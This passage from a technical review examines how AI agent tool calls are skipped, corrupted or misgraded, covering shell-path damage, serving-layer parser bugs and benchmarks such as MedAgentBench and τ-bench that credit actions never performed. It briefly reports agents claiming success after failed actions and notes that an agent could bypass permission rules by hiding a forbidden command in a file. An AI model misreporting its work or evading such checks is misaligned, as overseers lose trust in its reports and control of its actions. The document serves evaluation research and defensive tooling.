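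If 11.5% of AppWorld's 168 tasks changed in this way, equally in both directions, the ordinary agent would fail about ten of the 115 tasks it had solved on a second run. AgentPRO failed five. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks and models differ, but it means the five failures are not good evidence that AgentPRO lowers accuracy, or that it preserves it. To find out whether accuracy changes, Ren and Wang would need to run the ordinary agent again on the same tasks or, better, run both agents several times on all 168.

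The difference between 110 and 107 is also weak evidence for the automatic version, because both versions sent the model identical initial requests and merged the same stages on the 107 tasks they both completed.

The selection probably also favours the ordinary agent in the cost comparison. The ordinary agent's average comes only from successful runs, while AgentPRO's includes failed runs, which can use more tokens. In one later set of runs, 6.4% of attempts failed but used 15.3% of the tokens. However, the ordinary agent ran on an earlier version of the test software, so some of the measured saving may come from changes to that software.

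In a follow-up, Ren and Wang tried seven combinations of AgentPRO's mechanisms, with three attempts per task. Token savings look fairly stable across the combinations, ranging from 38.64% to 42.12%. The agent completed between 317 and 331 of 345 attempts (92% to 96%). The two combinations with 331 successes both used information from earlier runs, which for 107 of the 115 tasks included runs of the same task, so these combinations might do less well on new tasks.

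The time saving is less certain. The 6.61% figure covers model requests, running the programs and AgentPRO's own checks, but not setup or grading. With those included, four of the combinations in the follow-up took 48 to 51 seconds per attempt, compared with 41 for the ordinary agent. Setup and grading are unrelated to skipping calls, but a developer would have to measure the total time in their own system.

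### What went wrong in the failed tasks

Ren and Wang do not say what caused the automatic version's five failures or the always-on version's eight, so it is unclear whether any of them came from a false skip, such as a read that returned outdated data.

AgentPRO describes two tasks from the follow-up that had failures. In one, the agent had to correct a rent payment. One version failed because it sent the correction twice, not because it skipped an action. Another version used a newly available result, sent the correction once and passed.

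In the other task, the agent had to find money for a payment, and all three versions under comparison failed on the third attempt. One used 1.127 million tokens searching for funds, while another stopped after about 141,000. Ren and Wang found that neither the merging nor the code-checking rules changed anything in the run they examined, so those rules probably didn't cause the failure.

Rerunning each failed program from the same starting state, with the original reads restored, could reveal false skips. If the program then passed, the reused data would be the likely cause of the failure. Comparing success rates can't show this, because the model may write different code on every attempt.

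### Where the savings came from

On the 107 tasks that all three agents completed, the automatic version used 8.111 million fewer tokens than the ordinary agent. Input tokens made up 8.109 million of that reduction, and the amount of output was almost unchanged.

AgentPRO trimmed the prompt in all 107 of these tasks, reused reads in 78 and merged stages in 19. It also removed 144 turns in which the model would only have confirmed a login. Ren and Wang did not measure how much each rule saved here, so the benefit of removing the reads is not established. Trimming most likely saved the most, since in the follow-up's most economical version AgentPRO trimmed the prompt of every model request.

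A 42% saving in tokens may also be a much smaller saving in money. AI companies charge less for *cached input*, text the model has recently processed. For an earlier Flash model, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists off-peak prices per million tokens of $0.007 for cached input, $0.22 for new input and $0.66 for output. In that most economical version, about 85% of the tokens were cached input. At these prices, those cached tokens would make up only about an eighth of the bill.

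The examples that AgentPRO trims are the same in every request, so many of the tokens it saves would probably have been cached. The exact amounts will differ now because DeepSeek (2026) released a new Flash model with lower prices in September.

Removing calls could be worth more in an ordinary agent loop, where each call requires another model turn that processes the whole conversation again. According to Park and colleagues, with 100,000 tokens of context, a simple file search can cost the same as 10,000 tokens of new input, even if it returns almost nothing.

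But an executor usually can't avoid that turn by skipping the call, because the model has already written the call and needs another turn to receive the cached result or skip message. The harness has to act earlier, for example by supplying the fact before the model requests it, as observation binding does.

An executor that reuses a result avoids waiting for the tool. The ten-minute search cache in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* cut the question-answering agent's total search time by 19.3%, and a similar cache of web pages cut another agent's fetching time by 16.5%.

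## Calls altered or lost before they run: Claude Code's shell and Kimi K2

ToolGate, Locus and AgentPRO each decide not to run some calls. Software between the model and the tool can also lose a call without any such decision, by changing it or failing to recognise it. In the trace, the loss then often looks like the model's mistake.

In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens to commands sent to a *shell*, a program that runs commands given as text. They collected 47,828 shell calls from 261 working sessions in which six developers at one company used the programming agents Claude Code and Codex on Windows.

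### The path from a command to a program

A shell command passes through five steps, which Yang and colleagues call *hops*, before a program acts on it:

| Hop | What happens | How the command can change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool serialisation | The harness encodes the call's arguments | A faulty encoding alters the text, though none of the ten harnesses in the study did this |
| Host wrapper | The harness adds its own text around the command and starts a shell | Git Bash, a Windows version of the Bash shell, merges pairs of backslashes and cuts long commands |
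| Shell parse | The shell splits the text into commands and words | `cmd.exe`, an older Windows shell, stops at the first line break |
| Process interface | The operating system hands the words to the program | PowerShell 5.1 can lose quotation marks, so `print("hi")` arrives as `print(hi)` |
| Target parser | The program interprets the words | One web-fetching tool turns a backslash in an address into a slash |

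The line-break rule in `cmd.exe` can remove an entire action. Suppose the refund agent writes this command to pay back the customer's $60:

```
python -c "
import shop
shop.refund(60)"
```

`cmd.exe` passes on only the first line of a multi-line command. Python receives an empty program, runs it and returns a success code. The customer gets no money, but the trace contains a correct command followed by a normal-looking result. Qwen Code, another programming agent, starts commands through `cmd.exe` on Windows. When the team tested 31 multi-line commands this way, 30 ran as empty programs.

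On Windows, Claude Code's Bash tool uses Git Bash, where the damage is usually smaller. For example, `printf 'C:\\new'` should print the path `C:\new`. If Git Bash merges the two backslashes, the command becomes `printf 'C:\new'`. `printf` treats `\n` as a line break, so it prints `C:` on one line and `ew` on the next, without an error.

### Observing a command without running it

A trace contains the command the model wrote and the result that came back, but not what each hop received. Rerunning old commands to find out would be dangerous, since some of them delete files or send data. The team used *witnesses*, small programs that only record what arrives at a hop.

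Bash makes this fairly easy because it loads the file named in the `BASH_ENV` setting before it runs a command. The team put its witness in that file. When the harness started Bash as usual, the witness recorded the command and exited before Bash could run it.

In Bash, `"a\b"` and `"a\\b"` are the same word, so a plain text comparison would report a change that has no effect. The team therefore parsed both versions with the receiving shell's own parser and counted a change only if the meaning differed. This method agreed with human labels on all 115 pairs in a sample. Plain text comparison wrongly reported a change in 15 of the 35 pairs that had the same meaning.

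To find the cause of a failed command, the method works through three checks:

1. It parses the model's original text without running it. If the text doesn't parse, the model wrote a faulty command.
2. If the text parses, the method sends it through the witness. If it arrives changed, the path caused the failure.
3. If it arrives unchanged but starts another interpreter, such as Python inside Bash, the failure happened in that interpreter.

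The team also planted faults at known hops. In 30 of 168 trials, the fault changed what the program received, and the method identified the correct hop in all 30. It raised no false alarms in the other 138.

### How often the path changed a call

Most commands contain nothing that a hop could misread, so Yang and colleagues calculated their rates from *exposed* calls, which they selected by the calls' text alone. A Bash call is exposed if it contains a pair of backslashes, a *heredoc* (Bash's way of including several lines of text in a command) or at least 1,000 characters. A PowerShell call is exposed if it gives a program a fixed argument that is empty or contains a double quotation mark, a backslash or a space.

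In the replay, Claude Code's Bash tool changed 902 of 7,491 exposed calls, or 12.0%. It changed 67% of calls with a pair of backslashes and every call of 8,000 characters or more. Across both shells, the path changed 1,199 calls, or 10.0% of the exposed calls and 2.5% of all calls in the sessions.

Of the 663 calls that actually ran with merged backslashes, 535 (80.7%) returned no error, so most of these changes were silent. Cut commands are easier to notice, and all 11 in this group failed with an error.

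The 12.0% is a lower bound for these sessions because the replay used the shortest text that Claude Code adds around a command. Longer versions broke another 231 calls, all of which failed with an error. If all 231 were exposed calls, the rate would be about 15%, and the share of changed calls that failed silently would drop to about 59%.

Other people may see far fewer changes. Two developers from outside the company contributed sessions with 657 exposed calls, and the path changed 7 of them (1.1%), all silently. The operating system matters even more. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex pass the command to Bash as a single argument, and none of the 4,012 calls from nine developers changed. Commands can still change on Linux under Terminus-2, which types them into Bash as a person would. A tab can trigger automatic completion, and an exclamation mark can call up an earlier command.

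A separate experiment confirms that a correct command can fail solely because of how it reaches the shell. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QuoteBench*, ran the same model-written commands with and without one extra round of shell parsing. The extra round lowered success by 55 to 73 percentage points, depending on the model. Three-quarters of the tasks contain deliberately awkward text, so these figures measure how severe the damage can be, not how common it is. Between 23% and 47% of the failed runs returned a success code.

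### Failures blamed on the model

When a changed command does produce an error, the message describes the damaged text as if the model had written it. In the working sessions, 426 calls failed with a Bash or Python parse error. The path had broken 306 of these commands (72%), the model had written 84 incorrectly, and 36 failed in a later interpreter.

Yang and colleagues tested whether a language model could find the cause by reading the trace. They took 102 failures that two people had labelled identically and gave them to Qwen2.5-72B, using prompts from Who&When, a published method for deciding which agent and step caused a failure. According to the reference labels, the path had caused 56 of the failures. Given the whole trace, Qwen attributed 97 of the 102 failures (95.1%) to the agent's model and none of the 56 to the path.

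Having the judge go through the trace step by step didn't help much. It correctly attributed 29 of the 56 failures but wrongly blamed the path for 20 of the other 46. The witness method got 54 of the 56 right and wrongly blamed the path once.

The 95.1% figure applies to one rather old judge and to failures that produced an error message. A current model would probably do better, since it could notice clues such as an error on line 40 of a 30-line command. But often there is no such clue, because the trace doesn't contain the text the shell received.

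The agent has the same problem while it works. In one test, the team asked 13 models to save a change in Git, the version-control program, with a message containing quotation marks. All 13 wrote a correct command, but launching it through PowerShell damaged it. Only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message, and in 19 of the failed runs the agent reported success.

In the working sessions, the agent recovered from 162 of the 306 path-caused errors by retrying. It retried another 30 before giving up, and never retried the other 114. Each recovered call used 3.9 times as many tokens as one without an error. Switching models would have left the path unchanged, but anyone who counted these failures from the trace would conclude that the company needed a better model.

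### Delivering the command or refusing it

The team's fix, INTACT, puts the command into a form that the faulty hop does not parse. For Claude Code's Bash tool, it saves the command in a file and gives Bash a short instruction to run that file. The instruction has no backslashes to merge and is far too short for Git Bash to truncate.

Some commands have no safe form. `cmd.exe` cannot accept a multi-line command, so INTACT deliberately skips the call instead of letting it be silently dropped, and returns an accurate message about what did not run and why. In the refund example, the model would receive a message that the payment had not been made and could save the program as a file instead.

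During the last three weeks of the study, INTACT rerouted 3,577 of the company's Bash calls, including all 227 that would otherwise have been altered. Every rerouted call that ran arrived unaltered. The median delay was 4 milliseconds.

The team also built test tasks from the kinds of damage it had found. The agents failed 173 of these after a changed call. When the team replayed the recorded actions with the path repaired, 137 (79.2%) succeeded. It also replayed 187 failures without a changed call through the repaired path, and none succeeded, which is good evidence that the repair fixes only the path. The recovery rate might be lower for kinds of damage that the team had not seen.

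A launch can damage a command at two hops, and the first fault may hide the second. One PowerShell launch path caused 69 failures. Repairing only the first hop recovered 31, repairing only the second recovered none, and repairing both recovered all 69. A developer who fixed only the first fault might well blame the remaining 38 failures on the model.

Telling the model about the damage did not substitute for repairing it. The team tried returning the command as sent and as received and naming the faulty hop, but the two models tested did not do significantly better. A skip message helps if the model has another way to act, but here the model's next command had to go through the same faulty launch.

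INTACT makes the trace harder to read. In the Claude Code version, the transcript contains the instruction to run a file and only the first line of the original command, so an auditor would also need the file. The harness's permission rules must also check the original command, as they do in the Claude Code version, or an agent could get a forbidden command past them by putting it in a file.

Yang and colleagues deploy INTACT in a company's commercial desktop agent, which gives them an interest in its success. They have also released versions for Claude Code and other harnesses, so people can test the repair on their own commands.

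### Calls that the serving layer doesn't recognise

The commands above reached the executor, but a call can disappear earlier, in the *serving layer*, the software that runs a model and offers it to developers through an API. Tang and Zheng (2026) explain in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* that this layer translates in both directions. A *chat template* turns the conversation and the list of tools into one long text for the model. A parser then searches the model's reply for tool calls and turns them into structured requests.

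If the parser is built for a different format, as in the mismatches Red Hat describes, it passes the call on as an ordinary message. The harness usually treats that message as the final answer, so the agent stops.

This can happen in only some of a model's replies. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), 64 runs of one model ended because its last reply contained no recognised tool call. In 60 of those runs, the last reply was a tool call in a format that the serving program, Ollama, did not parse. Ollama had parsed the calls in 202 of the model's 277 replies, so a developer who tested the set-up with a single call could easily have missed the problem.

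Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, measured the effect by changing only the serving layer. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 0.00 on a set of simple function calls with the template and parser recommended for its model family, and 0.96 with a template and parser made for that particular model. In a follow-up with 200 requests, replacing both the template and the parser recovered 196 calls, but replacing only one of them recovered none, so an engineer who tried each fix separately would have ruled out both.

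A mismatch like this can also hide the difference between a weak model and a strong one. Wang and Sang tested five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 100 programming problems each, using the mismatched serving layer. The serving layer reported zero tool calls for both the smallest model and the largest, although the largest wrote 80 clear calls that the parser missed and the smallest wrote none.

Recovering the calls does not guarantee a better agent. In 115 simulated customer-service tasks, the repair raised the number of calls run from 0 to 636, but the number of tasks solved rose only from 7 to 10, a difference that could be due to chance.

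Tang and Zheng found another way to mistake a serving fault for a weak model. Ollama rejected every request that offered tools to Phi-3 or Gemma-3, so neither model ran. The harness saved the rejection as the model's reply. An analyst reading those records would score both models 0% for tool use, although both ran on another serving program, llama.cpp.

### Kimi K2 on vLLM

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In late 2025, it lost most of its tool calls when run on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. An engineer describes the investigation in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. On about 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's own API produced 1,286 valid tool calls and vLLM produced 218.

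The engineer found three causes:

- **A missing cue.** Kimi's template needs an instruction to add the text that marks the start of the model's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template only the settings that it explicitly declares, and Kimi's template did not declare this one. The prompt therefore stopped after the user's message, and the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying.
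- **A changed empty message.** When an earlier message contained a tool call and no other text, vLLM converted the empty text into a list. Kimi's template expected plain text, so it copied the list's programming notation into the prompt.
- **A strict parser.** The parser expected call identifiers such as `functions.search:2`. If the model wrote `search:2`, the parser crashed and vLLM discarded the whole call, even if the rest of it was valid. The model tended to write the shorter form after seeing similar identifiers earlier in the conversation.

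Only the strict parser discarded calls that the model had written. The other two faults damaged the prompt, so the model wrote fewer calls or wrote them badly. These two faults probably caused most of the missing calls, because most of the failures went away when the engineer built the prompt outside vLLM.

Moonshot corrected its template, and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM. The results then improved greatly:

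| Where Kimi K2 ran | Replies with a tool call | Valid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's API | 1,286 | 1,286 |
| vLLM, before the fixes | 248 | 218 |
| vLLM, after the fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 |

The figure of 1,007 comes from the engineer's results table. The accompanying text gives 971, without explaining the difference.

More than 300 calls were still invalid after the fixes. In some of them, the model had called a tool that was not available, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's API masks this fault in the model with a component called the Enforcer, which prevents the model from writing the name of an unavailable tool. The API's perfect score therefore reflects both the model and the Enforcer, and a developer who relied on it could blame vLLM for the model's mistakes.

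### What Moonshot's verifier compares

The test requests came from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which the company created after finding large differences between providers of its model. The verifier sends 4,000 requests to a provider and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's API. It uses two measures:

- *Trigger similarity* measures how well the provider and Moonshot's API agree on when to call a tool. Precision, *P*, is the share of the provider's tool-call replies for which Moonshot's API also called a tool. Recall, *R*, is the share of Moonshot's tool-call replies that the provider matched. The score is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).
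- *Schema accuracy* is the share of the provider's tool-call replies that contain valid arguments.

After the fixes, vLLM had a precision of 82.0% and a recall of 85.2%, which gives a trigger similarity of 83.6%. On this measure, vLLM had caught up with Moonshot's API, which averages only 84% when the company compares it with itself, because the model's replies vary from run to run. vLLM's schema accuracy was 76%.

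A provider can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In Moonshot's results from November 2025, every tool call from Groq was valid, so a test that checked only those calls would have given Groq a perfect score, but its trigger similarity was only 69.5%.

The verifier can show that a deployment is faulty but not where the fault lies, because a low trigger similarity could mean either that the model did not write the calls or that the parser lost them. Neither measure checks whether the provider called the same tool with the same arguments as Moonshot did. The copy of the test described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* stores the original calls so that someone could add this check.

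With Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI released a broader verifier that also tests images, long answers and programming. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company warns that users will lose trust in open models if they can't tell a weak model from a faulty deployment.

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues ranked Kimi K2.6 last of 17 systems in *AgentLens* (2026), their benchmark for programming agents. They attribute the result to OpenRouter, the service through which they ran the model, because most of the model's failed calls had the same mistake in the structure of their arguments. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than in the vLLM case. The agent often repeated the mistake after an error message had named the missing fields, and it succeeded when it used a simpler structure, so the model may be partly responsible. Running the same tasks through Moonshot's API would help settle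 the question.

### Who gets the bug report

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,037 well-discussed user reports about Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI, and identifies 255 bugs that appear only when a harness mishandles a particular model response. In one, a model wrote a commit message with a phrase in backticks. Gemini-CLI passed the message through a shell, which treated the phrase as a command and dropped it from the message.

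The most common symptom, in 108 of the 255 cases, was a wrong result without any warning. Lost or damaged calls explain only some of these. In half of the 108, the model ignored an instruction, and 28 involved unexpected arguments or a reply in a format the harness didn't expect.

In 168 cases (66%), users complained about the harness or submitted a correction to its code. Developers accepted a harness correction in 62 cases, blamed the model in 39, and responded without deciding what to repair in another 116. Users and developers openly disagreed in only 19 cases, in which developers blamed the model after users had blamed the harness. Chen and colleagues did not test who was right, so their figures don't show how often developers blame the model wrongly.

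## How benchmarks score actions that were never performed

Developers usually judge a gate, or a repair to the execution path, by running an agent on a benchmark and comparing scores. This works only if the score drops when a needed action is missing, and on some benchmarks it doesn't. The clearest case is MedAgentBench, where the harness runs none of the agent's writes but the agent can still get full credit for them.

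### One referral in MedAgentBench

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a simulated electronic health record with data on 100 patients. Two physicians wrote the 300 tasks. Half only require the agent to find information, and the other half involve changes to the record, such as documenting a blood pressure reading or ordering a test, a referral or a medication.

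The agent acts by writing web requests in the format of FHIR, a common standard for exchanging health data. GET requests fetch data and POST requests create new records. In one task, a clinician asks for a referral to orthopaedic surgery:

1. The agent writes a POST request containing the patient's number, the code for the referral and the clinician's notes.
2. The harness checks that the contents are valid JSON, a standard text format for data. It does not send the request to the record server.
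3. The harness returns the message "POST request accepted and executed successfully".
4. The agent has no reason to doubt this, so it ends the task.
5. The grader searches the transcript for POST requests that received the acceptance message, and compares their contents with the order that the task required. If they match, the agent passes.

The patient's record contains no referral at the end, and the grader doesn't check for one. In effect, the executor skips every write and returns a made-up result, which the grader accepts as evidence that the write happened.

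Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, traced this path through the benchmark's code. In 60 of the 150 action tasks, the grader uses only the transcript. In the other 90, it also reads the health record, for example to see whether the patient's latest test result calls for an order, but it still grades the order itself from the transcript. In all 150 tasks, the grader never checks for the record that the order should have created.

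A separate experiment confirms that the server does not save the writes. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small models on MedAgentBench 1,000 times in total. The agents wrote 189 service requests (the FHIR record type for referrals and tests), and the server held none of them afterwards.

### The maintainers' reasons

Jiang and colleagues explain in their paper that only GET requests reach the server, because the server takes about 90 seconds to start. If agents could change the record, the team would have to restart the server before each task to remove the previous agent's orders. Over 300 tasks run one after another, that would add seven and a half hours to the test of each model. The paper also accurately describes the grading as checks on the contents of POST requests.

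The scores are still a useful measure of whether a model can write the right order. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest success rate on action tasks, 71.33%. That is a reasonable estimate of how often it wrote an acceptable request, but a hospital could easily mistake it for the share of orders placed.

The simplification also hides errors from the agent. In the rerun experiment, Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to two addresses on the real server. The server created the order at the service-request address and rejected it at the general one. MedAgentBench's harness reports success either way, so an agent that uses the wrong address never gets the error message that would let it correct the mistake.

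This doesn't seem to have inflated the scores, since none of the 251 passing runs in the experiment used an address that the server would reject. But it means the benchmark can't test whether an agent notices a failed order and tries again.

*PhysicianBench* (2026) avoids the problem by giving each task its own record server in an isolated container, where the agent's POST requests create real entries. MedAgentBench's second version has better prompts and tools but the same environment. It remains in use, for example in *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks.

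### Phantom effects

In their audit, Bellibatlu and colleagues use the term *phantom effect* for a defect in which a tool reports success but the change it promises has not happened. They found no category for it in the earlier benchmark-auditing schemes they examined.

Every simulated environment leaves something out, so the auditors needed a rule for telling a reasonable shortcut from a defect. They consider a simplification harmless only if the interface discloses it to the agent, such as in a tool description, a prompt or a tool result. Code comments and research papers don't count because the agent never receives them. By this rule, MedAgentBench's defect is the false success message, not the missing write, and the maintainers could fix it by changing the message.

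The rule makes sense because a benchmark measures what an agent does, and the agent can respond only to the information it gets. A careful agent might place a referral and then search for it. In MedAgentBench, that search goes to the real server and finds nothing, so the agent may well place the referral again or use up its eight turns trying to work out what went wrong. The benchmark could therefore penalise checking that a hospital would want.

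However, telling an agent that its orders are not real may make it less careful with them. Running the writes avoids both problems. The rule also doesn't help people who see only the published score, which the auditors deliberately did not address.

The main audit covered 34 tools that are supposed to change data, in four benchmarks. It found seven defective tools or groups of tools, as well as MedAgentBench's reliance on the success message for grading. Several of the defects are missing side effects:

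- In τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, cancelling a flight booking does not make the seats available again. A comment in the code reads "Seats release not implemented!!!"
- In AgentDojo, which tests agents' security, the tool for inviting someone to a Slack workspace takes an email address for the invitation but never uses it.
- Another AgentDojo tool, which the team examined later, promises to email new participants in a calendar event. It has no access to a mailbox, so it cannot send anything.

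These figures don't show how common such defects are across benchmarks, because the team chose MedAgentBench and τ²-bench after learning of defects in them. The only rate it reports is for AgentDojo, where at least 5 of the 25 tools that change data differed from their descriptions.

The audit probably missed some defects. When the team planted 51 faults in real tools, its automatic checker detected 11, so a tool that passed may still have defects. The team found the MedAgentBench defects by reading the code, a check anyone can repeat, and reported them to the maintainers on 12 September 2026. It does not claim any particular published score is wrong.

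### Full marks for doing nothing

MedAgentBench at least requires the agent to write the correct request, but an agent can pass some tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, without doing anything.

The original τ-bench has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. Its grader compares the database at the end of a conversation with the expected one. Some tasks deliberately include impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket, find that the rules forbid the change and refuse. Since a refusal changes nothing, the expected database is identical to the starting one.

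*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent that returns only empty responses passes these tasks. It scored 38% on the airline tasks without looking up a ticket or answering a customer, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored about 35%. An executor that dropped every write would also leave the database unchanged.

Later versions correct many tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, an airline set from a university project that evaluates agents, keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks. It lists wrong answer keys, answers that contradict the airline's policy, unclear requests and dates in the past as faults, but doesn't list tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers now mark the original release as outdated, and in March 2026 they published τ³-bench with corrected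 tasks.

A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, as does doing nothing, so correcting the answer keys is not enough. The grader also has to check that the agent looked up the ticket or told the customer why it refused.

Maintainers can detect the fault by running an idle agent on their own benchmark. *MultiVerse* (2026) tested an agent that gives one uninformative reply and calls no tools. The agent passed none of the 397 tasks.

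### Checking the trace against a manual

A grader has to examine the trace to find out whether an agent looked up the ticket before refusing. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to generate such checks from a written procedure. In one example, a company's manual requires staff to check the warehouse before buying hardware. An employee asks for a monitor that is in stock, so the agent should call `check_inventory` and then `assign_warehouse_picker`, and should not create a purchase order.

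MANTRA has three basic types of check:

- **Required call.** The trace must contain a certain call, such as `check_inventory` for this monitor.
- **Forbidden call.** The trace must not contain a certain call, such as `create_purchase_order`.
- **Order.** One call must come before or after another. The other call is the *anchor*. If the agent may assign a picker only after checking the inventory, the inventory check is the anchor.

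Some ordering checks are conditional, such as "If the agent issues a refund, it must do so after checking the policy." An agent that does neither passes this check. An idle agent would therefore pass a benchmark that used only conditional checks, which is the same weakness τ-bench has. MANTRA also has a stricter ordering check, which fails unless both calls occur.

### How MANTRA builds and validates its checks

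A language model writes the checks, so some of them will be wrong. MANTRA looks for mistakes by having the model describe the procedure twice, in different forms:

1. The system selects related passages from the manual, and the model invents a concrete task based on them.
2. The model writes the checks for that task.
3. Separately, it writes a *world model*, which lists what must be true before each tool runs and what changes afterwards.
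4. A *solver*, a program that searches for cases satisfying a set of logical conditions, looks for traces of up to 16 calls on which the two versions disagree.
5. The language model proposes a repair, and the solver tries again, for up to five rounds.

The solver searches for traces that pass all the checks but break a precondition in the world model, which means the checks may be too lenient. It also searches for traces that the world model allows but that fail exactly one check, which means that check may be too strict.

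In the monitor example, the first set of checks required both calls but didn't specify their order. The solver found a trace in which the agent assigned a picker before checking the inventory. This passed the checks but violated the world model, so the system added a check on the order.

The final benchmark has 285 of the 703 tasks the system generated, in six areas that include airline service, cabin safety and office purchasing. The team discarded tasks that the automatic repairs couldn't resolve. It also inspected the validated tasks by hand and removed or edited a few. Some, for instance, accepted only one wording of a delivery address, so "UK" would have passed and "United Kingdom" would have failed.

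The same language model wrote the checks and the world model, so both could contain the same misreading of the manual. The solver would not detect this error because the two would agree. Anand and colleagues report finding no such case in their inspection.

### Most failures are missing calls

The team ran six models on every task five times, and the agents failed 10,895 checks:

| Reason for the failure | Failed checks | Share |
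|---|---|---|
| A required call was missing | 6,349 | 58% |
| An anchor was missing | 2,006 | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 2,184 | 20% |
| The calls were in the wrong order | 250 | 2% |
| The agent met none of several alternatives | 105 | 1% |

Missing calls and missing anchors together make up 76% of the failures. Agents seldom broke the procedure by taking the right steps in the wrong order. Most of the tools with the highest counts of missing calls only look up information, such as item details, stock levels or flight status.

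The 76% overstates how often agents left out a step. MANTRA counts a required call as missing if no call has the right arguments, so looking up the wrong item counts the same as looking up nothing. One omitted lookup can also fail several checks, once as a required call and again as an anchor. All six models are small or inexpensive, and stronger models might omit fewer steps.

One shop task shows why the lookups matter. A customer wants to swap an item in an order, but the order can no longer be changed. Qwen3.6, the strongest model overall, made six lookups in each of its five attempts and correctly changed nothing. Two weaker models looked up the order, immediately tried to swap the item, and failed all five times.

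An agent that did nothing would have left this order in the same state as Qwen3.6 did. A grader that compared only the databases would give both full marks, but MANTRA would fail the inactive agent for the missing lookups.

### Omitted calls and ignored results

In these tests, the model rather than the executor leaves out the call, so changing the executor's skip rules would not help. The model can cause a wrong answer either by never calling the tool or by calling it and ignoring the result.

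*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) distinguishes answers that use a tool's result from answers that a model remembers or guesses. The benchmark has 1,000 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, of which 750 need a tool. For these, a mock tool returns a value that differs from what a model would probably remember or guess. For example, a stock-price tool might return a price that the stock never had. If the answer contains that price, the model must have used the tool's result.

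A rule-based program and two language models label each run, and the majority decides. Soni's label for an omitted call is "Tool-Skip", although no executor is involved in the decision. The results for four of the 19 models in the main comparison are:

| Model | Used the result correctly | Omitted the call | Ignored the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% |
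| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model called the tool but added invented details. Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same overall score, but a developer would address their failures differently. Almost all of Qwen's failures are omitted calls, so requiring it to call a tool might fix many of them. That requirement would not help in the cases where Claude had the result and didn't use it.

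A model that calls tools often can still miss calls it needs to make. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool for 98% of the 250 questions that didn't need one, but omitted a fifth of the necessary calls.

Soni counts a call as omitted if the trace contains no executed call, so the label can also be applied to a call that the model made but the parser failed to recognise. Kimi K2 had this parsing problem on vLLM. Two other models had no executed calls on the questions that needed a tool, and both are absent from the main comparison. Soni suspects that the parser was partly responsible in the case of Mistral-7B. Some of the two models' answers cited a tool by name and gave a plausible value, so a reader of the answer alone would assume that the tool had run.

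### One run per task can miss an omission

An agent may also make a call in one run and omit it in the next. In the MedAgentBench rerun experiment, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B five times on each of 50 tasks, with identical inputs and some randomness in the model's choice of words. The agent wrote an order at least once in 43 tasks, but in 26 of those it also had at least one run without an order.

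The agent placed no order in 72 runs of these 26 tasks, and in 61 of those runs it declared that it had finished. Not every missing order was an omission, because some tasks call for an order only if a test result is low or out of date. But the right decision about whether to order is the same in all five runs of a task, so the agent was wrong at least once in each of the 26 tasks. MedAgentBench normally runs each task once, so it would record only one of these outcomes per task.

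The pass/fail verdict often didn't reflect the difference. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the orders varied from run to run but the agent got the same verdict every time, nearly always a fail. These rates come from a small, compressed model and would probably be lower for a better one.

### Required calls and gates that learn from answers

MANTRA's missing lookups are the calls that a cost-saving gate would be most likely to remove. If a shop requires a policy check before every refund, a gate trained on labels like ToolGate's would learn to skip the check because it seldom changes the answer.

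Better predictions would not solve this, because the label measures whether the call changes the answer, and the shop requires the call either way. Suppose that 3 of every 100 customers who ask for a refund are not entitled to one. A perfect gate would run the check for those three and skip it for the other 97, breaking the shop's procedure each time it skipped. Every customer would get the right decision, but the shop could not show an auditor that its agent had checked them all.

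The simplest remedy is to list the required calls and have the executor run them without consulting the gate. But many calls are required only in certain situations. In the hardware example, the agent has to check an older purchasing system only if the item is out of stock. A developer can handle this with a rule that blocks the executor from creating a purchase order until the older system has returned a result. The rule works whether the model omitted the check or a gate skipped it.

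Whether a cached result meets the requirement depends on the purpose of the call. If the shop only wants the agent to apply the current policy, a recent copy is enough. If a lender has to leave a record of each credit check with a credit agency, reusing last week's report does not create that record.

### What each grading method misses

A grader can examine the agent's final answer, the trace, or the final state of the data. The table applies each approach to the refund agent, on the assumption that the trace contains the calls and their results but no reliable record of which calls ran, and that every required call has a check.

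| What went wrong | Final answer | Trace | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model omits the policy check, and the customer is entitled to the refund | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it |
| The model requests the policy check, and the executor returns an invented result | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The model never requests the refund but tells the customer it has been paid | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
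| The model requests the refund, and the executor returns an invented "ok" | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
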